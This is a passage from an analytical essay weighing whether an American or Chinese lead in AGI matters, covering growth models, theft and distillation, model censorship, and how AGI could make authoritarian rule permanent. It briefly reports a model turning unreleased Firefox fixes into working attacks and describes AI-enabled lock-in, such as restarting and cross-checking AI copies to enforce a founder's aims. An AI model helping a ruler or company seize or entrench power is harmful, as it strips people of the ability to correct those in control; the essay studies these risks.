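where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time, and k sets how strongly size increases growth. Suppose one country starts with 60 per cent of world output and everyone else has 40. By the time the leader's economy has grown tenfold, the others' has grown only two and a half times, and the leader has 86 per cent. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period.

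America produces about 25 per cent of world output. If the countries that produce the other 75 per cent traded freely with one another, they would form a larger economy and outgrow America. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought thinks America could reach that share through its lead in AI, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable gain would take America to about 70 per cent. America and its allies together already have more than half.

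Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. But if economies were doubling every year or faster, a country could soon make up even a large loss.

Copying is harder to prevent. Foreign engineers can take apart any robot they buy, and competitors can train their own models on the outputs of an AI that is for sale. American companies would also have strong reasons to spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside America, so an American company might earn the most by having its AI tell German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots, and the machines they built, would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales.

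Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks America and its allies are most likely to make that effort by extending today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in America might also do it, since it could order companies not to sell. This conclusion is uncomfortable for anyone who wants a democracy to win, because competition and open trade, which most democracies value, would tend to erode its lead.

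Even an enormous economic lead could be temporary, because the leader would eventually run out of new technology to discover and the others would catch up. Forethought suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have little to fear from competitors. It's unclear, though, whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of the solar system.

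A single company would find this harder. Forethought imagines one that has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion worth of machines, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If its monopoly lasted nine months, its machines would have to double in number every month. Forethought calls this unlikely but "strikingly plausible".

All these calculations leave out war. A rival that feared becoming permanently irrelevant would have the best chance of stopping the process if it acted near the beginning.

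### What a winner would do next

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks what America would do if it reached AGI a year or two before China. It could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale, or ask the United Nations to approve air strikes on them. It could license its AGI to Beijing, or do nothing and have a year of rapid growth until China had AGI too. Gwern wants advocates of racing to choose a plan and explain why a real government would carry it out. Planning to ask the AGI for ideas doesn't help if nobody will accept any of the plans that would work. After 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann favoured bombing the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons. As Gwern says, that could in theory have preserved America's monopoly, but it was never going to happen.

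A leader has milder options than the ones Gwern lists. It could spend the year repairing its own and its allies' software, or building better defences, but even then it would have to move quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. More importantly, good defences don't stop a rival from building AGI, though they make its arrival less dangerous and so make it matter less who came first. Forethought's bloc is a better answer to Gwern because it could keep withholding chips and technology without using force, but it would have to do so for much longer than a year.

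Nuclear weapons make the violent options very unattractive. China has several hundred warheads, and the leader would have to be almost certain of destroying or intercepting nearly all of them. Even if AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, as Amodei thinks it might, a country that expected to lose its deterrent would put its forces on higher alert, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn. The leader would therefore face a period of great danger before it could safely dominate anyone, and a few months' advantage in AI seems unlikely to be enough.

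A rival could also attack first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage any project that is close to superintelligence, by hacking it or, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such threats could hold AI back for long, because algorithms would keep improving and projects would become better protected. But even a four-month delay would be enough to erase a four-month lead.

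### Theft and copying

A spy can steal an AI model by copying the numbers that make it up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts generally place AI companies at the second or third of five security levels, and that only the fifth would keep out the most capable governments. They think the companies are very unlikely to reach the top levels within a few months. A successful theft could wipe out the advantage of years of software progress overnight.

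Stealing the first builder's AI would not give the thief any chips to run it on. America has about 16 times China's computing power for AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If China stole an AI that could do AI research from an American company and had a sixteenth of the chips to run it on, it could run about a sixteenth as many copies. China's AI would then be as good as the American company's, but China would probably progress more slowly and fall behind again unless it kept stealing.

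Chinese developers can also learn from American models by distillation, without stealing anything from a company's computers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that America's advantage in computing power should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation removes roughly half of that lead. Any such estimate requires a guess about how Chinese developers would have done without American models to learn from. But this one fits the general pattern that following is easier than leading, because followers already know what works.

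### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks who invents a technology matters less than how widely a country uses it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were the ones that spread general-purpose technologies through their whole economies. Germany led the world in advanced chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but America became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to how many American industries adopted machine tools and how many ordinary engineers the country trained to use them. In the 1980s Japan seemed to be overtaking America in electronics, but American businesses put computers to wider use.

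Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Ding and Allan Dafoe, which suggests that a country is unlikely to turn AI advances into military dominance quickly, because armies still need large numbers of weapons. Ding's theory doesn't necessarily favour China, even though Chinese companies give away many of their models. He has argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them.

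Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from product development and adoption, both of which they expect to stay slow. Hospitals and armies can tolerate few mistakes, and some lessons come only from using a system in the real world. If they are right, a six-month lead in AI methods would give little advantage, because the rival would have the same methods before anyone could put them to use.

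Past technologies may be a poor guide to how fast AGI would spread, because none of them could learn how to install itself. Factories had to train people to use electric motors, whereas an AGI could read the manuals, redesign the factory and train the staff. It would still need permission to treat patients, and cement and machines to build a factory. The argument from slow adoption is strongest for medicine and heavy industry and weakest for AI research, where the developer can use its own AGI without anyone's approval. A company could therefore get far ahead in AI while the rest of the economy had hardly changed, though Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that such a company would not yet have much power over anyone.

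### Who is ahead now, and by how much

The best AI models since 2023 have all been American, and Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. This estimate counts an open model as having caught up if it is not clearly worse than the older closed one. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because American companies don't always release their best models.

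*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two Chinese models with earlier American ones on hacking only. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and AISI doesn't claim that Chinese developers will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October Epoch AI put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on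 a different set of cyber tests.

Some reports make the gap sound much smaller. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Heffernan gives a similar figure, 2.7 per cent, for users' ratings on Arena in March, when the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464. A percentage of a rating means very little here, because the scale has no natural zero. A 39-point lead means users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. That is a small advantage in a chatbot, but it shows little about which model would be better at AI research.

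The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that it could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

American companies are much closer to each other. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch found that no later model had led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leading model changed 17 times after February 2024 and that the typical model led for about seven weeks. Companies have held the lead somewhat longer than their models, because a company sometimes replaced its own leading model, as when OpenAI's o3-pro overtook o3.

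### Why the lead at AGI could be different

Chinese developers have kept within months of American ones partly because American companies sell their best models to the public. A company with AGI might keep it for its own research. Competitors would then have no outputs to train on, and they might not know what was possible. If the Institute for Progress is right, keeping AGI private could by itself roughly double America's lead.

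Chips may also matter more than they do now. China's many talented researchers help it make up for having much less computing power. Once AI does the research, the size of a country's research workforce will depend mainly on how many chips it has. A sixteenfold advantage in chips, which now gives a lead of about half a year, could then give a much longer one.

Other changes could shorten the lead. A government that tolerated being six months behind in chatbots would try much harder to steal or sabotage an AGI. Chip controls may become less effective if AGI is still many years away, since China would have time to build its own chip industry. And if AI progress slows before research is fully automated, followers will have time to catch up.

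A country's lead could also turn out differently from a company's. If AGI came soon, an American company would probably build it first, but it would be harder to predict which one. If progress sped up tenfold, a seven-week lead at the right moment would be worth more than a year of progress at the normal speed, so the winner might be whichever company had released its model most recently.

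## Whether American and Chinese AGI would serve different values

Even a long lead would matter little to most people if America and China would use AGI for the same purposes. Sam Altman thinks they wouldn't. He has asked whether America and its allies will spread AI's benefits around the world, or whether powers "that don't share our values" will use AI to entrench themselves. The investor Marc Andreessen contrasts the American way of life with a "much darker Chinese vision". Panickssery quotes both in his essay *China Derangement Syndrome*. He thinks most such remarks are about Chinese conquest, a fear he considers unfounded. He also names two other dangers, that China might permanently repress its own people and that it might become so rich and prestigious that other countries copied its system. Of the three, only conquest would impose Chinese values on people in other countries against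 their will.

A reply to the online forum question *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* says that, in the commenter's experience, people who dread a Chinese victory mainly worry that the far future would be much less valuable under Chinese control, and don't think China is more likely to lose control of its AI.

### Moral progress

Someone who cares mostly about the very long run can find the Chinese government's record appalling and still doubt that the government would repeat all of it once it had AGI. The Party censors and imprisons people largely because it fears them. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an Astral Codex Ten post, argues that Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against him if he controlled a technological singularity. Central planning, which caused so much misery under Mao, might also work tolerably well if a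 superintelligence did the planning.

This is probably too generous about the camps. By 1937 Stalin had defeated every serious rival, yet he had almost 700,000 people shot that year and the next. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* recounts a toast in which he promised to destroy anyone whose deeds or thoughts threatened the unity of the state. An AI that read everyone's messages might have reassured him that most of the plots were imaginary. But the campaign in Xinjiang also tries to change how people pray and which language their children speak, and a ruler who wants uniformity for its own sake has no reason to stop when he feels safe.

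The larger loss might be moral progress. Three centuries ago, hardly anyone in power thought that slavery was wrong, that women should vote, or that the suffering of animals mattered much. Opinion changed because reformers could publish, organise and embarrass their governments, and many of their movements began in the relatively open societies of the West. If people today are making mistakes as serious as slavery, a future that made current values permanent would be far worse than one that kept correcting those mistakes, even if people lived comfortably in it. Animals and digital minds (AI systems or simulated people that can suffer) would have the most to lose. There could be enormous numbers of both, and how people treated them would depend on whether anyone was free to argue that they mattered morally.

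The Party forbids much of what those reformers did. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, writes that personal freedom in China has grown immensely since the 1970s, but that the authorities strictly control the media, universities and online speech and have never allowed people to organise independently. The constitution rules out any challenge to the Party's leadership. An abolitionist society could not have operated under such rules without official approval.

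Taiwan shows that the obstacle is China's regime, not Chinese culture. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's heritage, became a democracy in the 1990s, and in 2019 was the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. So the argument gives no reason to fear a future shaped by Chinese people, and it would no longer favour America over China if China's government liberalised or America's became authoritarian.

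The West's record is more mixed than proponents of the argument suggest. Western thinkers also came up with fascism and the Marxism that China imported. Americans kill roughly ten billion land animals a year for food, most of them raised on factory farms, and only a small minority of Americans worry about digital minds. An authoritarian government can also enact moral reforms quickly, as China's Communists did in 1950 when they banned child betrothal and concubinage. But such a government can also stop people from proposing further reforms. The case for America is fairly strong if its people are still free to argue after AGI arrives.

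### Leaders and systems

Sceptics doubt that today's political systems reveal much about what would come after superintelligence. Few people in 1750 expected mass democracy, nationalism and the welfare state to follow the industrial revolution. Given this uncertainty, the table lists several things that might happen to power and gives a sceptic's view of whether it would matter in each case which country had been first. It assumes that the AI obeys somebody.

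| What happens to power | What the outcome depends on | Better first builder |
|---|---|---|
| One person controls the only superintelligence | That person's character | Unclear |
| One superintelligence looks after a large group | Who belongs to the group | Unclear |
| Several projects reach superintelligence together | How they get along | Neither |
| Propaganda and money come to decide elections | Whether officials can resist both | China, slightly |
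| Rulers no longer need workers or soldiers | The rulers' restraint | America, slightly |
| AI gives voters and officials much better advice | Whether they take it | Little difference |
| Governments carry on much as they do now | Existing institutions | America, clearly |

America has a clear advantage only in the last row, which the sceptic considers the least likely. The first row best illustrates the reasoning. Davidson points out that a ruler without rivals would have less reason to be cruel. With superhuman advice on how to help people, even a slightly kind ruler would do a lot of good. The greatest danger would be a ruler who enjoyed cruelty, and either country could produce one.

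Leaders within a country differ greatly. Mao's Great Leap Forward caused a famine in which around 30 million people died. Two decades later Deng Xiaoping, from the same party, let farmers sell their own crops and began the reforms that lifted hundreds of millions out of poverty. Deng was not a liberal, and he approved the killing of protesters in 1989, but he differed from Mao at least as much as most Chinese leaders differ from American ones.

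Which country builds AGI first can matter even if leaders differ far more within each country than the two countries differ on average. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an American victory had a 20 per cent chance of putting a cruel person in charge and a Chinese victory had a 30 per cent chance. Most of the variation would be within each country, but an American victory would still lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The variation within countries is a good reason to care about who rises to the top in each, perhaps more than about which country wins.

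The table also depends heavily on guesses about which rows are likely. Governments have survived railways, nuclear weapons and the internet with their constitutions largely intact. If AGI spread as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the last row would be the most likely, but an early lead would also matter less.

### The view from other countries

In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a LessWrong discussion, a citizen of neither country asks what life would be like for a foreigner under each system. The writer doesn't find it obvious which side to cheer for, and thinks China's governing class is much more intelligent than America's.

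One reply defends America as a country to which almost anyone can belong, pointing out that people from nearly everywhere have relatives or compatriots there and that men born in India run Google and Microsoft. America has recently naturalised more than 800,000 people in a typical year, while China's 2020 census counted fewer than 17,000 naturalised citizens in total. If an AGI served the nation that built it, a Nigerian would have some hope of joining that nation if it were America and almost none if it were China. Another participant says American intellectuals argue about whether to put America first, whereas people in China were usually confused about what other policy a country could have.

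A third participant objects that such replies compare the American people with the Chinese leadership. This is a good objection, because a government-controlled AGI would follow a president's orders, and foreigners would find little comfort in knowing that many Americans disagree with him. The same participant suggests that the best argument for America is that Trump will leave office within four years and someone more ethical may replace him.

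*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a June 2026 post by a citizen of an American ally, narrowly prefers an American victory but doubts that a Chinese one would be much worse. In the comments, the author suggests that America could use AI to automate its sanctions. The American government has already sanctioned Francesca Albanese, a United Nations expert on the Palestinian territories, and officials of the International Criminal Court. Automated sanctions could make it financially impossible for people anywhere to oppose American policies. Foreigners have no vote in America and limited access to its courts, so the institutions that protect Americans from their government might not protect anyone else.

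The two sides also disagree about who would share the wealth. One participant in the LessWrong discussion expects China to distribute the proceeds of AGI more fairly, because in America the rich have taken most of the gains from 50 years of rising productivity. The post from June 2026 also uses how a country shares its wealth now as a guide to what it would do with more. But another participant points out that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" and prefers supporting strategic industries to giving consumers money. American voters who lost their jobs to AI could elect a government that shared the wealth, while Chinese workers would depend on the Party changing its policy.

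Little of this helps a farmer in Kenya, since a government can be generous to its own citizens and give foreigners nothing. America was long the world's largest donor of foreign aid, and its programme against HIV saved millions of lives, but in 2025 the Trump administration closed the agency that ran most of its aid. China has built roads and ports across Africa, mostly by lending the money. AGI could make aid so cheap that even a slightly altruistic winner might end poverty everywhere, though nobody could force it to.

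China's official position is designed to appeal to such countries. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, holds that every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or political system, and opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become a game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. A country that is behind and short of chips would benefit from such principles, so China's support for them is weak evidence of what it would do if it were ahead. But they respond to a real grievance. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built and governed.

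Most people in other countries don't seem to trust either the United States or China. For *How People Around the World View AI*, Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively, and it reported medians across those countries.

| | Trust | Don't trust |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that Pew interviewed more than 28,000 people outside America between January and April 2025, and that 55 per cent trusted their own country to regulate AI. America is not more trusted than China everywhere. At least six in ten people in India, Israel, Kenya and Nigeria trusted America, but more people trusted China than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia. In Spain, 54 per cent of adults under 35 trusted China, compared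 with 21 per cent of those aged 50 or over.

Pew asked about regulating AI, which is much milder than ruling the world with AGI, and people's answers mostly followed their general opinion of each country. In Turkey, 57 per cent of those who liked America trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 per cent of those who didn't. The survey therefore can't establish which country would be the better winner, but it does show that Americans who want to win on the world's behalf lack the world's support. Even among Americans, only 44 per cent trusted their own country to regulate AI.

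### What ordinary people would do with the power

American and Chinese AGI could serve different values if each followed the wishes of its people and those wishes differed. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* examines an extreme case through a survey that asked 3,082 adults in six countries whether evil people should suffer forever. One statement in the survey was that if hell didn't exist, "we should create it".

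To exclude careless answers, the analysis included only the 1,084 people who had passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, and given roughly consistent percentages when asked what share of people deserve happiness and what share deserve torment. Some of these respondents agreed that people should create hell, chose "forever" as the right length of punishment for the worst people, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. They made up 11 to 14 per cent of respondents in America, Britain and Pakistan, compared with 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

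These numbers are surprising, especially for China, where most people aren't religious. They suggest that fantasies about damnation exist even in a secular one-party state. But the gap between America and China may come largely from the method. The researchers recruited Americans and Britons through one online service and everyone else through another. When they tried the second service in America, about 14 per cent of respondents were atheists or agnostics, compared with 39 per cent from the first. A more religious American sample might have given answers closer to the Chinese ones. Translation could also have changed the meaning of the questions, and paid respondents may simply have been expressing disapproval of "evil people".

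The Party, rather than China's 1.4 billion people, would direct a Chinese AGI. It has over 100 million members, and the same essay offers a guess that between 5 and 25 per cent of them are true believers in communism and most of the rest are careerists. The essay cites a Pew analysis finding that 40 per cent of members believe in feng shui, which conflicts with Marxist materialism. It describes the Party's present outlook as pragmatic technocracy. If that is right, a Chinese AGI would be more likely to serve the Party's wish to stay in power than a utopian doctrine.

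### What the models refuse to say

Current AI models provide some direct evidence of the values that governments and companies try to give them. Since August 2023, Chinese law has required anyone who offers generative AI to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". The 12 official values include patriotism and harmony, but also democracy and freedom, which the Party interprets in its own way. Models must not produce content that incites people to subvert state power. Under a technical standard from 2024, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. Some of the permitted questions concern China's political system and history, so a developer can't comply by making its model avoid politics altogether.

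*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models from several countries and found, as one would expect, that those from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others. Russian models refused very often when asked in Russian. But the study sometimes counted an answer as a refusal when the model replied that it had no information about the person. Claude and GPT also refused more often in Chinese than in other languages, which is very unlikely to come from a bias toward Beijing.

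A Chinese model might also refuse political questions because it is cautious about everything. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), which argues that authoritarian control of information carries over into models' refusals, tests for this by pairing 58 political requests with 58 non-political ones of similar severity. It then compares the gap between Chinese and American models on the two sets to see whether it is larger for the political requests. The test can't be very precise because it includes only four models from each country. Eight models can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so even if the division by country produced the largest gap, a random division would match it one time in 70.

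These restrictions may be superficial. The June 2026 post quotes an audit that found that DeepSeek's model often included sensitive facts in its reasoning but left them out of its answers. Chinese developers train their models on a lot of Western text, and a participant in the LessWrong discussion says that the models often express Western-sounding attitudes. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to discuss forbidden topics. So censorship in today's models is better evidence of what the Chinese government can make companies do than of what a Chinese AGI would care about.

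People with power over American models have tried to steer them too. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of them. Two months earlier Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. The next version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions.

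The June 2026 post compares DeepSeek's silence about the Tiananmen Square protests to an American model's refusal to explain how to make methamphetamine. The techniques may well be similar, but the American model's refusal is meant to protect people from a dangerous drug, while DeepSeek's silence is meant to protect the Chinese government by keeping citizens from learning what it did to them.

Americans also have more ways to avoid a model whose politics they dislike. Trump's order covers only what the government buys, so a company can sell any model it likes to everyone else, and a user who dislikes Musk's opinions can switch to Claude. China's rule applies to every AI service offered to the public in China. The American advantage depends on there being several good models to choose from. If xAI alone had AGI, Musk could give it his own opinions, and Americans who disagreed would have no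 other AGI to use.

### An AI that serves everyone

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a goal for superintelligence, called coherent extrapolated volition, that was meant partly to give people less reason to fight over who builds it. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", rather than obey its builder or do what people say they want today.

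Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with a man who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this and wanted to help him would give him box B. The AI would do the same for everyone, allowing for mistaken moral beliefs as well as factual ones. It would act where people's corrected wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

If this worked, it wouldn't matter much whether Americans or Chinese built the AI, since both versions would start from the same eight billion people. Sincere communists and sincere liberals each think that anyone who understood history well enough would come to share their views, so both should expect the AI to end up agreeing with them. The argument from moral progress would be weaker too, because a Chinese-built AI would work out what people would conclude after centuries of free debate as well as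 an American one would.

The proposal is much less attractive to anyone who mainly wants power. Xi might believe that a wiser Chinese people would choose the Party, but he has never let them choose in an election and would be unlikely to trust a machine to predict their choice. Many sincere believers would refuse too. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that fanatics care more about confirming their beliefs than about the truth, and might accept only a method of extrapolation that was guaranteed to confirm them. Yudkowsky suggested that even terrorists, if wise enough to align a superintelligence, might be humble enough to include the whole world. The essay replies that terrorists could steal the alignment method and still lack that humility.

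People who accepted the idea could still fight over the details. The first builder would have to decide whether animals and future generations count, how much a person can be changed before the result stops being that person's wish, and how much agreement is enough. Small differences in these choices might lead to very different futures. People's improved wishes also might not agree on much. William MacAskill once suggested the simpler alternative of giving each of ten billion people an equal share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and letting them trade. That requires less agreement about values, but a country that expected to win everything would have to settle for a share proportional to its population, which for America is about 4 per cent.

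A rival would also need to know that the builder had kept its word. If an American president announced that his AI served all of humanity, the Chinese government could not easily check whether it secretly served him. Yudkowsky himself later described coherent extrapolated volition as far too complicated a goal for the first AI anyone tries to build. The first AGI would therefore have to do something more limited, probably under its builder's instructions, and everyone else would have to hope that the builder eventually gave up control.

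## Whether AGI would make authoritarian rule permanent

People who think the whole future depends on who builds AGI usually fear a regime that can't fall. Even a regime that falls can do enormous harm first. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* points out that the Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years. But most of what the regime had imposed ended when it fell.

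80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who calls a dystopia "a dark age in our story" if it leaves humanity's prospects intact, and an existential catastrophe if it destroys almost all of humanity's potential. A regime could destroy that potential without lasting for millions of years, for instance by surviving until some outside disaster killed everyone, but it would have to outlast the ordinary causes of collapse.

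### How authoritarian regimes have ended

A dictator's own colleagues are usually the greatest danger to him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed about two thirds of them and popular uprisings about a tenth, though a coup often just replaces one dictator with another.

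| Cause | Example | How AGI might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | Deng Xiaoping dropped much of Mao's programme after Mao died in 1976 | AI enforces the founder's wishes after his death, or medicine keeps him alive |
| Elite split | Portuguese officers overthrew their country's dictatorship in 1974 | AI watches officials and officers, and can replace them |
| Revolt | The Romanian army joined the crowds against Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989 | AI finds the organisers early, and armed drones don't change sides |
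| Military defeat | The Allies destroyed Nazi Germany in 1945 | The regime has weapons nobody can match, or no rivals |
| Economic failure | Suharto resigned in 1998 during Indonesia's financial crisis | Machines produce enough to pay for the regime whatever its citizens do |

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was the main weakness of totalitarian regimes. These try to remake how people think and live, whereas ordinary dictatorships mostly want obedience. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and might have ruled for life if he had started fewer wars. Stalin and Mao did rule for life, and were very secure even while millions of their subjects starved. Caplan therefore thinks communism changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for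 the old policies, rather than because, as many believe, it didn't work. Reform began when conditions were comparatively good. He thinks the Soviet Politburo could have avoided the collapse of 1991 by considering only hardliners for the leadership in 1985.

The new leaders softened largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can keep its future leaders from learning this by isolating the country, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that other countries can overthrow it at little risk to themselves. Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes will face this dilemma as long as free countries exist.

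AGI might help authoritarian governments stay in power. A government with millions of AI researchers could keep up with foreign science without sending students abroad, and it could choose successors more reliably. In 2008, Caplan imagined brain scans and genetic tests that would keep secret sceptics out of the party leadership, and life extension that would keep the founder in power. An AI that had read an official's messages for twenty years might detect his doubts more cheaply than a brain scan could. In Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan sums up the technological danger as "anything that helps solve the problem of succession".

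He is much less worried about better surveillance of the general public, which is what many people imagine when they think of AI and dictatorship. The Soviet Union after Stalin kept its citizens in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Better cameras might have caught more dissidents, but in his account a reformer at the top brought the system down.

This account fits China less well, because Caplan thinks China has been authoritarian rather than totalitarian since Deng's reforms. Authoritarian governments have historically lasted a long time, and he thinks comparisons with other countries demoralise their officials only mildly, because their own citizens can live reasonably well. Free countries therefore threaten the Chinese Communist Party less than they threatened the Soviet one. Succession could still cause the Party trouble. Xi Jinping abolished the presidency's term limits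 in 2018, which makes it harder to predict when and how a successor will take over.

### What facial recognition has done so far

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides some good data on how AI affects the risk of revolt. It tested whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition, and whether the purchases reduce later unrest. The study matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with nearly three million government contracts. About 28,000 of the contracts were between security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI.

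Unrest led security agencies to buy more AI. When a prefecture (a city and its surroundings) had about 18 more incidents of unrest in a quarter, its security agencies signed about 0.7 more AI contracts in the next quarter. The quarterly averages were 2.4 incidents and 1.7 contracts. In standard deviations, a measure of how much something varies, a rise of one in unrest was followed by a rise of about 0.2 in purchases. Some other local change might have caused both, so the researchers also isolated the unrest that local weather helped to produce, and the estimated effect grew to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

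The effect of AI on unrest is harder to measure. Police buy more AI where there is more unrest, so a simple comparison could make the technology look useless or even harmful. Beraja and colleagues again used the weather, because when there was unrest elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain helped to predict whether a given prefecture would have some too. They found that weather that favoured unrest had less effect where the police already had more AI. An extra standard deviation of AI cut the weather's effect by a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies.

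Departments that bought AI also hired fewer police a year later, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. This is modest evidence that AI can reduce a ruler's dependence on human enforcers.

The estimates are imprecise, and in the simplest version the margin of error for the reduction runs from almost nothing to about half. The weather varied at random, but departments chose how much AI to buy, so those that bought the most may have been better at suppressing protest in ways the researchers couldn't measure. News reports may also miss incidents, though the researchers found similar counts in other sources and argue that Chinese censors mostly tolerate reports of local unrest. They don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

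The estimates, even if exactly right, concern only crowds. Facial recognition can identify a new face at a demonstration, but it can't predict which Politburo member would become another Gorbachev. If Caplan is right about what ended the worst regimes, AI has so far improved a defence against protest that already worked well.

The purchases also helped the companies. Two years after winning its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, a 49 per cent increase that included software for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a companion paper by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially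 in years of unrest. It found no such pattern in purchases of American AI. The buyers' political institutions tended to get worse at about the same time, but a government that is becoming more repressive would want surveillance anyway, so the imports may be a result of the decline rather than a cause. Still, China's AI could help to preserve dictatorships that China doesn't control.

### How AI could preserve a ruler's aims

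Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how AGI could solve the problem of succession in *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought dates to October 2022. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to build an institution that pursued almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This claim doesn't address how likely anyone is to build one.

The institution would have to preserve its values exactly. Human institutions can't, because each generation learns its beliefs imperfectly from the last. Computers can store several copies of a file and repair any copy that differs from the majority. Suppose there are five copies, and each has an independent one in a thousand chance of having a particular error in a given year. The majority will be wrong only if at least three copies have that error in the same year, a chance of about one in 100 million. More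 copies would lower the chance further.

People can change what a constitution means without changing its text, so the institution would preserve an interpreter as well as the text. This could be an AI that understood what the founders wanted or, if the technology ever exists, a detailed simulation of a founder's brain. If a new question came up in 500 years, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original interpreter, explain the situation and ask what to do.

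AI systems that govern a country have to learn, and learning could change their goals. The institution could guard against this by regularly restarting them from a saved version and having many copies check one another's decisions. Monthly restarts would prevent an AI from slowly coming to doubt the founder's ideas, as a human official might before rising to lead the party.

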